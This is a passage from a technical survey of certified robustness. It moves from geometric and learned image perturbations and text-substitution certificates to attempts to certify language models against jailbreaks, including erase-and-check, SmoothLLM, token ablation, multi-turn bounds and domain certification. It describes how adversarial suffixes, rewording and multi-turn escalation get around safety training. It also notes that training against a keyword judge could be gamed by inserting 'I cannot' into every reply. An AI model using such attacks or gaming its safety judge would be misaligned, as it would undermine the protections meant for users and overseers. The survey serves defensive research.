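|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG's MNIST network, ±30° | No | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| CGT on MNIST, ±30° | Yes | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, ±10° | No | 74 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| CGT on CIFAR-10, ±10° | Yes | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CGT on Tiny ImageNet, ±5° | Yes | 32.2% | 17.4% |

Yang, Laurel and colleagues concluded that training for certification and using a fast, imprecise verifier is more effective than applying a precise verifier to other networks. Super-DeepG's results weaken that conclusion. On the 100 CIFAR-10 pictures used for DeepG, the CGT network is also certified on 65, and on MNIST a sample of 100 is too small to separate 98% from 94.2%. However, the CGT network's clean accuracy over the whole CIFAR-10 test set is still nine percentage points higher than that of DeepG's network,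 and its MNIST certificates take less than a thousandth of a second each.

As with norm balls, training fits a network to one kind of bound. When Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran CGT's interval verifier on DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, the share it certified levelled off at 23% however finely they divided the range, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

In one experiment, CGT lost almost no accuracy. Yang, Laurel and colleagues trained networks to predict a steering angle from pictures of the road, and bounded the prediction for rotations of up to 2 degrees. An ordinarily trained network had a mean error of 6.07 degrees, and its certified range was 180 degrees wide, too wide to show where the car would go. With CGT, the mean error was 5.36 degrees and the certified range averaged 5.43 degrees wide. The ordinary network had overfitted, and CGT's intervals happened to reduce the overfitting. Dropout,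 a standard remedy for overfitting, lowered the error further, to 4.85 degrees, but its certified range was 178 degrees wide.

In each case, the proof covers every angle in the range under the stated interpolation formula, and nothing in the specification is learned. The researchers assume that the formula matches what a tilted camera would record, and that a tilt of this size doesn't change the right answer.

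### Voting over brightened and rotated copies

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) adapts randomised smoothing to the same problem. Its classifier applies random amounts of the change being certified to copies of the picture, then takes a majority vote on the label. Suppose an attacker brightens a picture by b and the classifier then brightens each copy by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Together, these changes equal a single random brightening whose average has moved by b, so the radius formula for Gaussian noise applies to b itself. If σ = 0.4, a label that wins at least 84% of the votes is safe against any shift up to 0.4, or 40% of the range from black to white.

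On an ImageNet picture, that shift is an ℓ2 distance of about 155, while the norm-ball certificates in earlier sections reached no further than 3. The number of pixels no longer matters because the noise has only one dimension. Li, Weber and colleagues call a change resolvable when applying it twice equals applying it once with a different parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable because two blurs make one stronger blur. Their brightness certificates assume no clipping, but an image file can't store a value brighter than white, and after clipping, two brightenings may no longer equal one.

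Rotation is not resolvable, because each rotation interpolates, which blurs the picture a little. Turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 therefore gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30. The certifier instead rotates the picture to many fixed angles and takes an ordinary Gaussian-noise vote at each, which gives an ℓ2 radius around each rotated picture. It also computes an upper limit on the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any intermediate angle and the picture at the nearest fixed angle. If every radius is larger than this limit, the label is constant over the whole range of angles.

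The table gives results on 500 ImageNet pictures. The undefended network in the last column has 74.4% clean accuracy.

| Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
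| Scaling, ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

Smoothing works very well for brightness changes. It lowers clean accuracy by about two points and guarantees 70% accuracy, where an undefended network falls to 18% under attack. For rotation and scaling, the guarantee isn't worth the lost accuracy. Under the same attacks, the smoothed networks reached 37.8% for rotation, no real gain over undefended networks, and 36.4% for scaling, a loss of 13 points. Clean accuracy also fell by more than 20 points in each case. Certifying one ImageNet picture took between about 200 and 2,000 seconds.

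Li, Weber and colleagues trained their model on randomly altered copies of the inputs, with a penalty for inconsistent answers across copies. The training loss did not include the certified bound. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, as with other smoothing methods.

These regions are long but very thin. The set of all rotations of one picture is a curve through the space of pictures, and a photograph of the same object at a slight tilt will almost never lie on it, because the light and sensor noise will also differ. Li, Weber and colleagues thickened the curve a little by combining changes. They certified 26.8% of ImageNet pictures against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 20%. Allowing an extra ℓ2 change of 0.05 reduced this only to 26.6%, but 0.05 is very small, enough to change a single colour value by 13 of its 256 levels.

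Some evidence, but no proof, suggests that the benefits extend beyond the certified region. A network smoothed for a combination of blur, shift, brightness and contrast was tested on CIFAR-10-C, whose corruptions include fog, snow and frost. At the most severe setting, it classified 67.4% of pictures correctly, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method designed for such corruptions. On the ImageNet equivalent, AugMix did better than the smoothed network, with 25.7% against 21.9%.

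### Regions learned from examples

Nobody has a formula for snow or evening light. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned such changes from pairs of pictures, an original and an altered version of it. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that encodes the alteration as a list of hidden numbers z and learns to recreate the altered picture from z and the original. Its generator g then defines the region:

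S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

This is the earlier construction with g in place of T and z in place of θ, except that g is a neural network that may be inaccurate. A proof over S(x) covers the pictures that g can generate. Whether it covers real snow depends on how well g imitates snow.

Wong and Kolter tested this coverage on pairs from the test set. For each real altered picture, they looked for the permitted z whose generated picture came closest, and recorded the remaining error. The mean error was 0.005 for twelve kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for changes of lighting. The real pictures therefore lie near the region but not in it, so a certificate over the region doesn't strictly apply to them. They also proved that a sufficiently well-trained model has a small error, but the theorem covers only alterations like those in the training data, so it doesn't guarantee a small error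 for a kind of weather missing from that data.

The choice of ε also limits coverage. The three values used for CIFAR-10 were the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of encoding size, so even the largest region leaves out a quarter of the encodings.

Wong and Kolter trained classifiers on the worst z that an attack could find. At the largest ε, accuracy under attack was 55.6%, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary network, and clean accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 94.6%. On three corruptions absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 89.9%. In the lighting experiment, where the network had to identify materials in a scene, clean accuracy dropped further. Compared with training on real pictures under varied lighting, the same method reduced accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 45.2% to 41.7% and raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4%. The worst-case scores were measured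 under attack. The certificates came separately, from randomised smoothing with noise added to z, so here too the training loss contained no proved bound.

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) replaced the vote with a deterministic proof. They joined the generator and classifier into one network that takes z as input and returns a label, then verified it over a ball of radius δ. Image generators usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that standard ReLU verifiers can't handle exactly, so the researchers enclosed it between straight lines. When a proof failed, they checked whether the supposed counterexample was real. If it wasn't, they tightened the lines around that point and tried again.

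They attempted 100 correctly classified pictures for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per picture:

| Learned change | Certified at δ = 0.1 | Certified at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 11 |

The rows are hard to compare because δ has no fixed physical meaning. A δ of 0.5 may be thick fog for one generator and light mist for another, and its effect also varies from picture to picture. The 94 certificates for blur could mean the classifier is very robust to blur, or the generator hardly blurs anything. A generator that ignored z and returned the original picture would make every correctly classified picture certifiable. The certified score therefore needs to be accompanied by a separate test of coverage, such as Wong and Kolter's error on real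 test pairs.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the generator. They show generated samples from across the region, cite Wong and Kolter's theorem, and recommend that people inspect both the generated changes and the counterexamples. Someone can look at a counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator made the mistake. A successful proof produces no image to check, so a kind of snow missing from the generator's output would go unnoticed.

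They trained no network on the bound, but they compared three training methods. For sheared MNIST digits at δ = 0.1, the verifier certified 62.4% of the tested pictures with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training on pixel noise, and 86.6% with a method that anticipates the shear. Clean accuracy was 97.9%, 97.0% and 97.2%, respectively, so anticipating the shear greatly increased the share of certified pictures while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The classifiers were much smaller than those in common use.

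A generator can even replace a known formula. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses one for rotations and shifts of MNIST digits, and reports limits on pixel values about 40% closer together on average than DeepG's. Closer limits make proofs easier. But they enclose only the pictures the generator produces, whereas DeepG's enclose every picture the rotation formula can produce, so the guarantee depends partly on how accurately the generator reproduces real rotations.

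### Synonyms and single letters

In text, the permitted changes can be listed. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gave each word a set of allowed substitutes and let the attacker replace any number of words. A language classifier represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. For each position in the sentence, the researchers took the smallest box containing the vectors of all the allowed words, and passed these boxes through the network with IBP.

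One certificate of this kind covers many sentences. If "moving" in "The film is a slow but moving portrait of grief" has four allowed forms, including the original, and "film", "slow", "portrait" and "grief" have three each, the certificate covers 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 sentences. A review with 40 replaceable words and four choices for each has 4⁴⁰ versions, or about 10²⁴, and IBP covers them all with about two passes through the network.

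The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word. If two synonyms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their box includes (0, 0) and (1, 1). A unit that adds the two coordinates gives 1 for both words, but IBP allows anything from 0 to 2. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) reduces this error by using only weighted averages of the words' own vectors. This makes the bounds exact for each unit in the first layer, so the unit in this example gets the single value 1. Later layers use ordinary intervals.

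Both groups trained their networks on the bound. Jia and colleagues' networks kept 75% accuracy under attack on film reviews, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on random substitutions. They lost some accuracy on unaltered reviews. Huang and colleagues reported only a small loss of accuracy on unaltered text.

The proof covers every combination of the listed substitutions, but the list is the weak point. Jia and colleagues built theirs automatically from word vectors arranged so that synonyms lie close together, so this part of the specification is learned. They assume that each substitution preserves the meaning, and that many substitutions together still do. "Slow" might become "gradual" in a sentence about the weather, but not in one about a dull film. As described earlier, certified training on synonyms can also make a classifier less likely to notice when a word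 changes to its opposite.

A list of synonyms doesn't cover typing errors. For those, researchers use edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Lipschitz certificates can use this distance too, since Brau and colleagues' definition of robustness works for any measure of distance between inputs. The Lipschitz constant is then the most the margin can change per edit.

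A simple classifier shows how to find such a constant. Suppose it gives every run of three neighbouring letters a score between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin is the sum of these scores. Replacing one letter affects at most three runs, each by at most 0.2, so the margin changes by at most 0.6. Inserting a letter moves everything after it along by one place, but the later runs still contain the same letters, so their sum doesn't change and the limit of 0.6 still holds. Two edits can therefore lower the margin by at most 1.2, so a text with a margin of 1.5 is safe against any two edits.

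In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) worked out such constants for convolutional networks that read text letter by letter. They trained the networks to have a constant of 1, and each certificate takes a single forward pass. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, they certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two.

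These figures are low, since a classifier that gave every article the same category would have 25% certified accuracy at any distance if the four categories are equally common. But even one edit allows many changes. A 100-character text in lower-case letters and spaces has about 5,300 neighbours one edit away and roughly 14 million two edits away.

Nothing in this specification is learned, and the proof covers every edit within the limit. The specification assumes that a few edits never change the right answer, but whether that holds depends on the task. Changing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe". Both sentences belong in the same news category, so a certificate for topics can correctly cover both. A classifier that judges whether the text calls the drug safe must give them different answers, and a certificate at distance one would guarantee that it gets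 one of them wrong. By contrast, replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits and does not change the meaning.

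## Can a language model be certified against altered prompts?

Researchers can prove some things about how a language model handles altered prompts, but most of these proofs concern a filter in front of the model or a vote over its replies. The text classifiers in the previous section chose from a fixed list of labels, so a certificate only had to show that the label stayed the same. A chat model writes replies of any length, and two replies can be equally harmful without sharing a word, so researchers have to define "safe" before they can prove that a reply will be safe.

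Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, write this definition as a function JB, short for "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. JB takes a reply and returns 1 if it is objectionable and 0 if it isn't. In practice JB may be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model, so a proof about the model's replies is a proof about what JB returns.

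The input also differs, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attacker can make longer. The change doesn't have to be subtle, because the attacker is usually the person typing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that could cover them all at once. Most methods therefore treat the model as a black box.

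### Checking the prompt with parts removed

Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced, certifies a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens and an attacker adds 15 more at the end. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If any version looks harmful to the filter, the procedure rejects the prompt. With d = 20, one of the versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the procedure flags the altered prompt too, whichever 15 tokens the attacker chose. In general, for any added text of at most d tokens:

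detection rate on altered harmful prompts ≥ filter's detection rate on the originals

The proof needs no assumption about how the filter works. It also extends to text added elsewhere in the prompt, as long as the procedure removes every piece that the attacker could have added. This takes many more checks. For a prompt that arrives with 40 tokens, the counts are:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Limit | Versions to check |
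|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 tokens | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 tokens | 4.6 million |

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. The chat model Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, detected 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test requests. These are also the certified detection rates. The DistilBERT filter took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover one block of up to 30 tokens, and 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens.

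The procedure makes a difference for DistilBERT. Without it, an attack that added 20 tokens made the filter miss every harmful request.

Every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, it would reject 2% of safe prompts after 21 checks and 46% after 611. Real errors are not independent, and Kumar and colleagues reduced them by training DistilBERT on safe prompts with parts removed. It accepted about 98% of safe prompts even with blocks of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2 had no such training. It accepted 97% when the procedure removed up to 20 tokens from the end, but its accuracy fell faster when the removed block could be anywhere, and the researchers stopped at 12 tokens. (They generated the safe prompts with ChatGPT and took the harmful ones from an existing collection, so DistilBERT may partly have learned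 to tell the two sources apart.)

The certified score is just the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, so it is the same for every d. A filter that flags everything scores 100%, and training on this score alone would reward such a filter. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate. Certified accuracy for images doesn't have this problem, because a classifier that always gives the same label gets most test pictures wrong.

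The guarantee covers only added tokens. A reworded request counts as a new prompt, which the filter may not flag. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a verifier to look for such gaps. It represents harmful content as regions in a classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes from a text, and checks whether the classifier flags every point in those regions. Classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B all had gaps. As with the boxes around word vectors, though, a region may include points that no actual text produces.

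### Voting over randomly changed prompts

SmoothLLM protects a model's replies against altered prompts. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A function called JB classifies each reply as jailbroken or not, and the system returns a reply whose classification matches the majority. Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM after noticing that a common attack, which adds a string of meaningless text to a request, usually stops working when a few characters change.

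The certificate assumes that the added text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack works if fewer than k of its characters change and always fails otherwise. Under this assumption, counting the possible changes gives α, the probability that a randomly changed copy of the prompt gets a harmless reply. The binomial formula then gives the probability that at least half of the replies to N such copies are harmless, which is 99.4% if α = 0.8 and N = 10.

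The formula is proved, but it assumes that the attack is k-unstable, which no developer can check for attacks that nobody has tried. The smoothing theorem for images needs no such assumption because it uses a vote share measured on the input itself.

In tests, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of the meaningless-text attack to below 1%. Against an attack that rewords the request in ordinary language, it only halved the success rate on GPT-4 and on Vicuna, an open model. SmoothLLM also made the model less useful. With 20 copies of the prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

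The judges also made some results misleading. When Robey and colleagues changed too many characters in a prompt, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Several judges, including one in common use, classify that reply as a jailbreak, so heavier changes sometimes appeared to make the defence worse.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and it failed. As more characters changed, attack success declined along an exponential curve and levelled off above zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, called (k, ε)-unstable: once at least k characters of the added text have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. This gives:

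α ≥ (1 − ε) × probability that the random changes hit at least k characters of the added text

In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and the defence picks 24 at random to change. On their fitted curve for Llama 2, the attack's success rate falls below 5% after six changes, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. The random picks include at least six of the added characters 97.8% of the time, which makes α at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives the defence a success probability of over 99.99%.

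The inequality is proved, but that last figure is too optimistic, because ε comes from a curve fitted to many attacks. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives 5% of the changes, and then voting removes nearly all of the risk. It could also mean that one attack in twenty survives every change. Voting does nothing against those attacks, so the true figure would be at most 95% however many copies the defence used. The definition requires ε to hold for each attack separately, and the fitted curve doesn't show that. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fit may not carry over to other attacks or models.

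*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes no assumption about the attack. As in the smoothing theorem, it calculates the worst result for the vote across every permitted change to the prompt. It does this by solving a knapsack problem, which means finding the most value that fits under a weight limit. However, it certifies only that the model does not output the word "sure". Many harmful replies to harmful requests begin with that word, but a model can comply without using it.

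### Hiding tokens at random

Another kind of random change hides parts of the input. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed this method for images. It classifies an image repeatedly, using a random subset of the pixels each time, and takes a vote among the results. On ImageNet, the median certificate guaranteed that changing up to 16 pixels would not change the prediction.

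*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to prompts. The system hides a random share of the user's tokens, records whether the model refuses or complies, and takes a majority vote over many trials. Because ordinary language models handle prompts with missing words badly, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on prompts with randomly hidden tokens, using the standard loss for the correct safety label. They called this noise-augmented alignment tuning. As with training an image classifier on noisy pictures, the loss contains no bound, but lowering it should allow larger certificates.

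Let the prompt have n tokens, of which each trial keeps k, and let the attacker replace r of them. The probability that a trial hides all r replaced tokens is:

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In a share ρ of the trials, the model receives the same input as it would have without the attack. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other trials, so the refusal share can fall by 1 − ρ and the compliance share can rise by the same amount. Refusal is then sure to win only if its original lead is greater than 2(1 − ρ).

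Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm wrongly require only that the lead be greater than 1 − 2ρ, a threshold that is too low by exactly 1. In their main setting, each trial keeps 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for a single replaced token. The correct condition then requires a lead above 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1, while the theorem requires a lead above only 0.4. One counterexample is a model that complies when a particular token is in its input and refuses otherwise. On a prompt without that token, the lead is 1, so the theorem certifies the refusal, but replacing one token of the prompt with that token puts it in 70% of trials and flips the vote.

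The paper reports that 73.5% of harmful requests in this setting are certified against five replaced tokens, and that the average radius is about 14 or 15 tokens. The proof supports neither figure. Even under the incorrect condition, the average couldn't be that high, because a unanimous vote over 100,000 trials would certify at most seven tokens at 99.9% confidence.

A valid certificate requires keeping less than half of the tokens. If each trial keeps 10%, the correct condition allows at most six replaced tokens, but the paper reports a median of 28. The model also scores only 34.2% on MMLU at that setting, compared with 67.9% when it keeps 70% of the tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. In tests under attack, the defence reduced one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is a good result and doesn't depend on the theorem, but it isn't certified.

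### Guarantees over a whole conversation

A user can also lead a model towards a harmful reply over several messages. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability that a conversation stays safe for k turns. The attacker may see each reply before choosing the next message, but every message must be within five character edits of a given reference message.

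If the model stays safe with probability at least p at each turn, whatever has happened before, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.95, this lower bound is 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. Liu and colleagues improve the bound by grouping conversations by a numerical summary of their text. They use one safety rate for turns that stay within a group and another for turns that move between groups. In their 20-turn example, a uniform rate of 0.9 gives a bound of 12%, while 17 turns within a group at 0.98 and three moves between groups at 0.7 give 24%.

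They applied the method to six models, none released after 2024. The test conversations, 100 in total, escalate gradually towards a harmful request. The measured columns show the share of conversations in which every turn passed the safety judge.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 28% | 8% | 46% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 13% | 55% | 38% |
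| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 18% | 62% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 22% | 65% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 28% | 74% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 32% | 78% | 62% |

For Llama 2, the bound falls further, to 5% at 15 turns and 2% at 20. It shrinks by about 18% with each turn, and GPT-4o's shrinks by about 11%, so both still decay exponentially. Liu and colleagues prove that without some structure of this kind, no rate better than p^k is possible in general.

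The percentages in the table are estimates, although Liu and colleagues call them certified. The formula requires the worst safety rate over every conversation in a group and every permitted message, which they estimated from 100 random samples per group. A 100-character message has roughly 10^16 variants within five edits, so the sample would almost certainly miss a rare message that reliably breaks the model. They also formed the groups from safe conversations, and acknowledge that an attacked conversation may fall outside every group.

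The paper's arithmetic is also inconsistent. The figures in the table come from a combined formula, which equals the grouping bound multiplied by β once for every move between groups, where β is the probability that a conversation keeps most of its safety margin from one turn to the next. Since β is at most 1, the result can't exceed the grouping bound. Yet for Llama 2 at five turns, the paper reports 36% for the combined formula and 34% for grouping alone.

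Measured safety was always above the bound, which Liu and colleagues find reassuring, but this is weak support because their test conversations followed fixed templates. They describe these as a weaker attack than the adaptive original, and a stronger attack could push measured safety below the bound. The escalating messages also go far beyond five character edits, so the guarantee wouldn't have covered them anyway.

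### A judge that looks for keywords

The default judge in this study checks each reply against two lists. A reply that matches a refusal pattern, such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable to", counts as safe. A reply that matches no refusal pattern but contains a listed phrase, such as "bomb", "illegal drug" or "how to make", counts as unsafe. All other replies count as safe.

Even if the 36% for Llama 2 were a valid bound, it would mean only that, with probability at least 36%, each of the five replies either contains a refusal phrase or contains none of the listed phrases. A reply that opens with "I cannot recommend this" and then gives full instructions passes this check, as do harmful instructions that avoid the listed phrases. The check also fails harmless replies, such as a recipe that explains how to make bread.

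These errors would matter more if a developer trained a model to raise the bound. The easiest way to do that would be to put "I cannot" somewhere in every reply, which would bring the bound to 100% without making any reply safer. The theorem would still be true, because it holds for any definition of "safe".

A trained classifier is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, but it also makes mistakes, and those mistakes affect the guarantee. When Liu and colleagues switched to one for Llama 2, the five-turn bound fell from 36% to 33% while measured safety rose from 55% to 59%. The model was the same, so these numbers depend partly on the choice of judge. Erase-and-check depends on a judge in a simpler way, because its filter checks only the prompt and people can label a test set of prompts in advance.

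### Proofs about the transformer itself

None of these methods examines the language model itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved something about the weights of a tiny transformer. It has one attention layer and none of the other layers that normally process each token. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. They trained 151 such models, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

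They proved a lower limit on the model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The guarantee uses no norm ball, and every input has an undisputed right answer. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. That would be infeasible for a larger model, so they looked for shorter proofs based on how the model works.

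The model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each step up in value multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Because attention computes a weighted average, a model that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the more varied ones. Checking only the simple sequences, and assuming the worst about their order, takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence. This check proves that the model's average accuracy is at least 95.3%.

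Shorter proofs gave weaker results. One of these, which used more of the explanation, took about 2²¹ operations and proved a bound of 70.2%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this trade-off as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the worst-case assumption that also makes IBP loose. An explanation leaves small parts of each weight matrix unexplained, and a proof has to assume that these parts combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention pattern one by one, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

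Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with real language models but prove a different kind of property. To interpret a model, researchers often train a replacement network that imitates part of one layer and has units, called features, that people can label. An auditor might use these features to infer that a prompt is about growing a pathogen. Ladner and Althoff asked whether the imitation stays accurate when synonyms replace words in a sentence. For each layer, they used a verifier to find a bound δ on how much any coordinate of the replacement's output can differ from the original's over a whole region of altered inputs.

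Their main results are for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but they also verified single layers of models with around a billion parameters. The gap was substantial at every layer of GPT-2 and grew in later ones. They then applied certified training inside a language model by training a replacement network for one layer directly on the verifier's bound. This reduced the proved gap by about 90% and also made the network harder to attack.

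The labels an auditor would read remained unstable. The verifier checked whether a sentence's 20 strongest features stay among the strongest under synonym changes, and could prove this for only two or three of them. GPT-2 itself is probably part of the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word for 21% of sentences. Ladner and Althoff also point out that a replacement network with the same features always switched on would get a perfect stability score while revealing nothing about the model, so they need the bound on δ as well. Even a replacement network that imitates the model accurately may have no feature for some unsafe behaviour.

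Ladner and Althoff have not verified GPT-2 as a whole. A proof for the whole model would have to show that every altered sentence stays inside the region assumed at each layer. They instead built each region from a sample of altered sentences, and at layer 6 the region was about five times too small for the proofs of neighbouring layers to connect.

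## Can the chance of a harmful output be bounded?

Instead of proving that altered prompts leave a model's behaviour unchanged, a developer can try to limit how often the model produces anything harmful. A language model usually draws each token at random from a list of probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different replies, and even a well-behaved model may have a small chance of giving a harmful one. Write P(harm | x) for that chance on prompt x. A developer might hope to prove any of these statements:

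- **Every prompt:** P(harm | x) ≤ ε for every x that anyone could type.
- **One prompt:** P(harm | x) ≤ ε for one particular x.
- **A distribution of prompts:** P(harm | x) averages at most ε when x comes from a fixed source, such as last month's users.

Only the bound for every prompt holds against an attacker who can choose the prompt freely.

### Every prompt, one reply at a time

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes VALID, a system for developers who want a chatbot to keep to one subject, such as medicine. VALID uses a capable general language model, L, and a much smaller guide model, G. The developer trains G from scratch only on text about the permitted subject. G computes a probability for the reply without using the prompt.

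For a prompt x, L proposes a reply y of N tokens. The system accepts the reply if:

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

The developer sets the threshold k. If the reply fails, L proposes another, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer. The chance that the system gives any particular reply y then satisfies, for every prompt x:

P(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof is short. If L(y | x) is above the threshold, the system never outputs y in response to x. If it isn't, each of the T attempts produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and adding these probabilities gives the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise it.

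Suppose k = 2 and T = 1. For an off-topic reply of ten tokens, L gives each token a probability of 0.1 and G gives each 0.01. L would produce the reply with probability 10⁻¹⁰, but the threshold is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, so the system rejects it. An attacker can get the reply accepted only by finding a prompt for which L has a chance of 10⁻¹⁴ or less of proposing it. Telling the model to repeat the reply works against the attacker, because it makes the reply more probable under L. For an on-topic reply, G might give each token 0.05, which raises the threshold to about 10⁻⁷, so the system accepts it.

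Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic test replies, 95% of the off-topic ones had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three domains. Bounding every off-topic reply in the test set is harder. In the medical system, which used Llama 3 8B as L, a limit of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of on-topic replies. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the score fell from 73.4% for L alone to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰. (The score counts a question if L picks the right option and the system accepts the reference answer, so it doesn't grade replies that the system writes itself.)

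These limits apply to single replies, and a harmful message can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding the bounds for all forbidden replies is intractable. For forbidden replies of N tokens, the sum equals 2^(kN) × T times G's chance of producing any of them. With k = 2, T = 1 and N = 100, the multiplier is about 10⁶⁰. To get a bound below 1, the developer would have to know that G produces such a reply less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, which no feasible amount of sampling could show.

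The difference affects the paper's example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one reply from a forbidden list per year. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹, which is right if the list contains one reply. With 1,000 replies, the chance of getting any of them could be 1,000 times higher, so the limit would have to be about 10⁻¹².

The guide, G, also ignores the question when it assigns a probability to a reply. It gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about filing tax returns or showering, though the answer is good only for the first. A small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from its opposite either, so dangerous medical advice may pass as on-topic. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID probably can't align a model, only keep it on topic. That is still useful for a narrow chatbot. For a general assistant, the developer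 would have to train G on nearly every subject, and G would then give many harmful replies a much higher probability.

### One prompt and a tree of replies

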